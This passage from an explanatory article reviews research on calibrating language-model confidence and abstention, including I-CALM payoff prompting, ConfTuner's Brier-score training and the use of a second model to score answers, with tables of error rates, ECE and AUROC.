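Even on the same kind of question, showing that a gate is safe takes many questions with known answers. If 12 of 100 accepted answers are wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 19%. Shen used 200 questions per test to look for thresholds that would keep the error rate below 20% with 95% statistical confidence. Shen found one for only 3 of 22 combinations of model and question set, all with Qwen models, and found none for a 10% limit.

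In two of those three cases, the gate accepted at least 93% of the answers, so the error rate among accepted answers depended mostly on the model's overall accuracy. In the third, Qwen2.5 14B on TruthfulQA, the gate accepted 44% of answers and lowered the error rate from 21.5% to 14.2%.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

Another approach is to ask the model to withhold doubtful answers. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined a request for confidence with principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence" and payoffs of 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". The points appeared only in the prompt and weren't used to train the model.

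A model with a chance $p$ of being right has an expected payoff of $p - (1-p)$ for answering. This is more than 0.4 only when $p$ is above 0.7, so a model maximising its points would answer only when it was at least 70% sure.

Whenever a model declined to answer, the researchers asked for its best guess, which showed whether it had withheld a right or wrong answer. The table shows results on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many of them obscure.

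| Model | Method | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Ordinary prompt | 97% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | Told to say "I don't know" if unsure | 29% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | Threshold on stated confidence | 56% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 56% | 35.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Ordinary prompt | 96% | 68.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | Told to say "I don't know" if unsure | 0.2% | 12.1% |
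| Llama 3 8B | Threshold on stated confidence | 45% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 45% | 51.5% |

I-CALM lowered the error rate for both models, but each answered far fewer questions and withheld about a fifth of its correct answers. For GPT-5 mini, a simple threshold on stated confidence did slightly better than I-CALM at the same number of answers. Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM improved the targeting of withheld answers by an average of 28.7% over the best alternative, but this average combines improvements of 78% for Llama and 16% for a Gemini model with an 8% decline for GPT-5 mini.

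The models also don't seem to calculate expected payoffs. In a test without the principles, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100 should have made GPT-5 mini answer only when it was over 99% sure. Its error rate barely changed, at 42.5% compared with 41.8%. When "I don't know" was worth 40 points and a right answer only 1, the model should never have answered, but it still gave about two-thirds of the answers it would have got right. A company therefore can't set a precise confidence threshold by choosing payoffs and would have to test how the payoffs affect each model.

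I-CALM doesn't give a model new knowledge, and Zong and colleagues tested it only on short factual questions. In an answer with several claims, the model might need to withhold one claim and keep the rest.

### Training a model to state its chances

Training can change how a model ranks its answers as well as the general level of its scores. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, trained models with a version of the Brier score. After each answer, they read the probability $q_i$ that the model would state each confidence $i$ from 0 to 100. They then adjusted the model's parameters to reduce

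$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is 67%, the lowest expected loss comes from always stating 67. The method therefore needs only right-or-wrong labels, and nobody has to supply the correct confidence for each question.

Li and colleagues trained the models on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and tested them on other questions too. The table shows ECE before and after training.

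| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.631 → 0.421 |
| TriviaQA | 0.190 → 0.039 | 0.430 → 0.355 |
| GSM8K | 0.190 → 0.128 | 0.131 → 0.130 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.377 → 0.196 | 0.479 → 0.348 |

Average AUROC over these four sets and one more rose from 0.592 to 0.674 for Llama and from 0.616 to 0.686 for Qwen. The scores therefore became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, an improvement that Platt scaling can't produce.

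Calibration improved much less for Qwen, even on the kind of question used in training. The proof shows which confidence would minimise the loss, but training may not reach it. For both models, calibration also improved less on every set of unfamiliar questions than on HotpotQA.

Outsiders can't train closed GPT models this way, so Li and colleagues trained a Llama model to rate GPT-4o's answers. Using its ratings instead of GPT-4o's own stated confidence lowered average ECE from 0.164 to 0.097, but raised AUROC only from 0.595 to 0.628.

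### Confidence from another model

Researchers were using Llama to judge GPT's answers by 2023, when GPT-4 didn't give users its token probabilities. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023) measured confidence in each GPT-4 answer by the token probability of Llama 2's own answer to the same question. GPT-4 had stated a confidence of exactly 0.9 on half the questions, so its scores couldn't rank those answers. Llama 2's probabilities could, because they were almost all different.

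The researchers measured average accuracy as a system accepts more and more answers, starting with the most confident. The average was 80.5% with GPT-4's stated confidence and 82.1% with Llama 2's probabilities. A weighted average of the two did best, at 83.4%. Giving Llama 2 a weight of 0.1%, just enough to break ties between GPT-4's scores, produced most of that gain.

The method works when the same questions are hard for both models. But Llama 2's confidence is computed without GPT-4's answer, so it is the same whether that answer is right or wrong. Using Llama 2's probabilities alone raised GPT-4's average AUROC only from 0.646 to 0.657, and on TruthfulQA it lowered AUROC from 0.665 to about 0.54.

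Hayes and colleagues trained a Qwen model to predict whether an answer is right, given the question and the answer. The training data were 32,419 labelled answers from seven models, including GPT-5.6. On new questions, the trained model had an AUROC of 0.863, compared with 0.610 for stated confidence. Its average AUROC was 0.814 for thirteen models absent from its training data, including GPT-6 Astra.

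This improves ranking much more than recalibration can, but the system still needs local testing. On four unfamiliar open-weight models, its ECE was 0.259, and Platt scaling with about 100 labelled answers reduced it to 0.076. The system also relied partly on labels naming the benchmark and the model that wrote the answer. Without them, its AUROC fell from 0.863 to 0.813, and a company checking answers to customers' questions would have no benchmark name to supply.
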